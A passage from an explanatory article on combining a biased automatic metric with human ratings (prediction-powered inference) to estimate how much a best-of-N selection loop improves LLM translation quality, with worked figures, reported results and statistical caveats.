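               + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference)
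                 on rated prompts
```

Each difference is the loop's score minus the single attempt's, and λ is the weight given to the metric. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the metric gain is 8 points on the unrated prompts and 9 on the rated prompts, where people find a gain of 3. The estimate is 0.5 × 8 + (3 − 0.5 × 9) = 2.5 points. If the metric adds 5 undeserved points to every loop output, the first term rises by 2.5 and the correction in parentheses falls by 2.5, so the inflation cancels out.

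The metric can therefore be badly biased and still help, as long as its differences correlate with the human ones. When unrated prompts greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 saves about 16%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of human-rated translations from 2022 to 2024. With an LLM-based metric alone, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time contained it only about 30% of the time. Combining the metric with human ratings brought that rate close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone.

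The best metric for each dataset reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 9% to 19%, and BLEU, an older word-overlap metric, reduced it by 0.3% to 4%. With the best metrics, 200 ratings are as informative as 220 to 246 without a metric. A metric that ranks whole systems well may still save few ratings. For Japanese-to-English translation, XLsim had the highest correlation with the human ranking of systems (0.987) but saved only 5.6% of the ratings.

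The standard test can produce too many false positives when the sample is very small. In simulations with 20 rated examples and no real difference between systems, it found a difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, stayed close to 5%. The ratings must also come from a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume earlier results don't influence what people rate next. If raters concentrate on outputs that look suspicious, the ordinary formula no longer applies.

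The metric saves fewer ratings when it was also used to select the outputs, because accepted outputs have similar scores, which are less useful for distinguishing better outputs from worse ones. In the earlier bell-curve model, score and quality have a correlation of 0.5 among attempts at one prompt, which would save 25% of the ratings. Among the top 10% of outputs by score, the correlation falls to 0.23, and the saving falls to about 5% when estimating their average quality. The saving is about 16% when comparing those outputs with unselected single attempts, because the single attempts' scores still vary widely.

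Gao, Sicilia and Shi did not test this effect separately, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions. A metric that the loop doesn't use may save more, but only human ratings of outputs accepted by the same loop at the same threshold can show whether it does. If people rate only ordinary first attempts, the correction can miss the errors that selection favours, and the estimate may again be too high.
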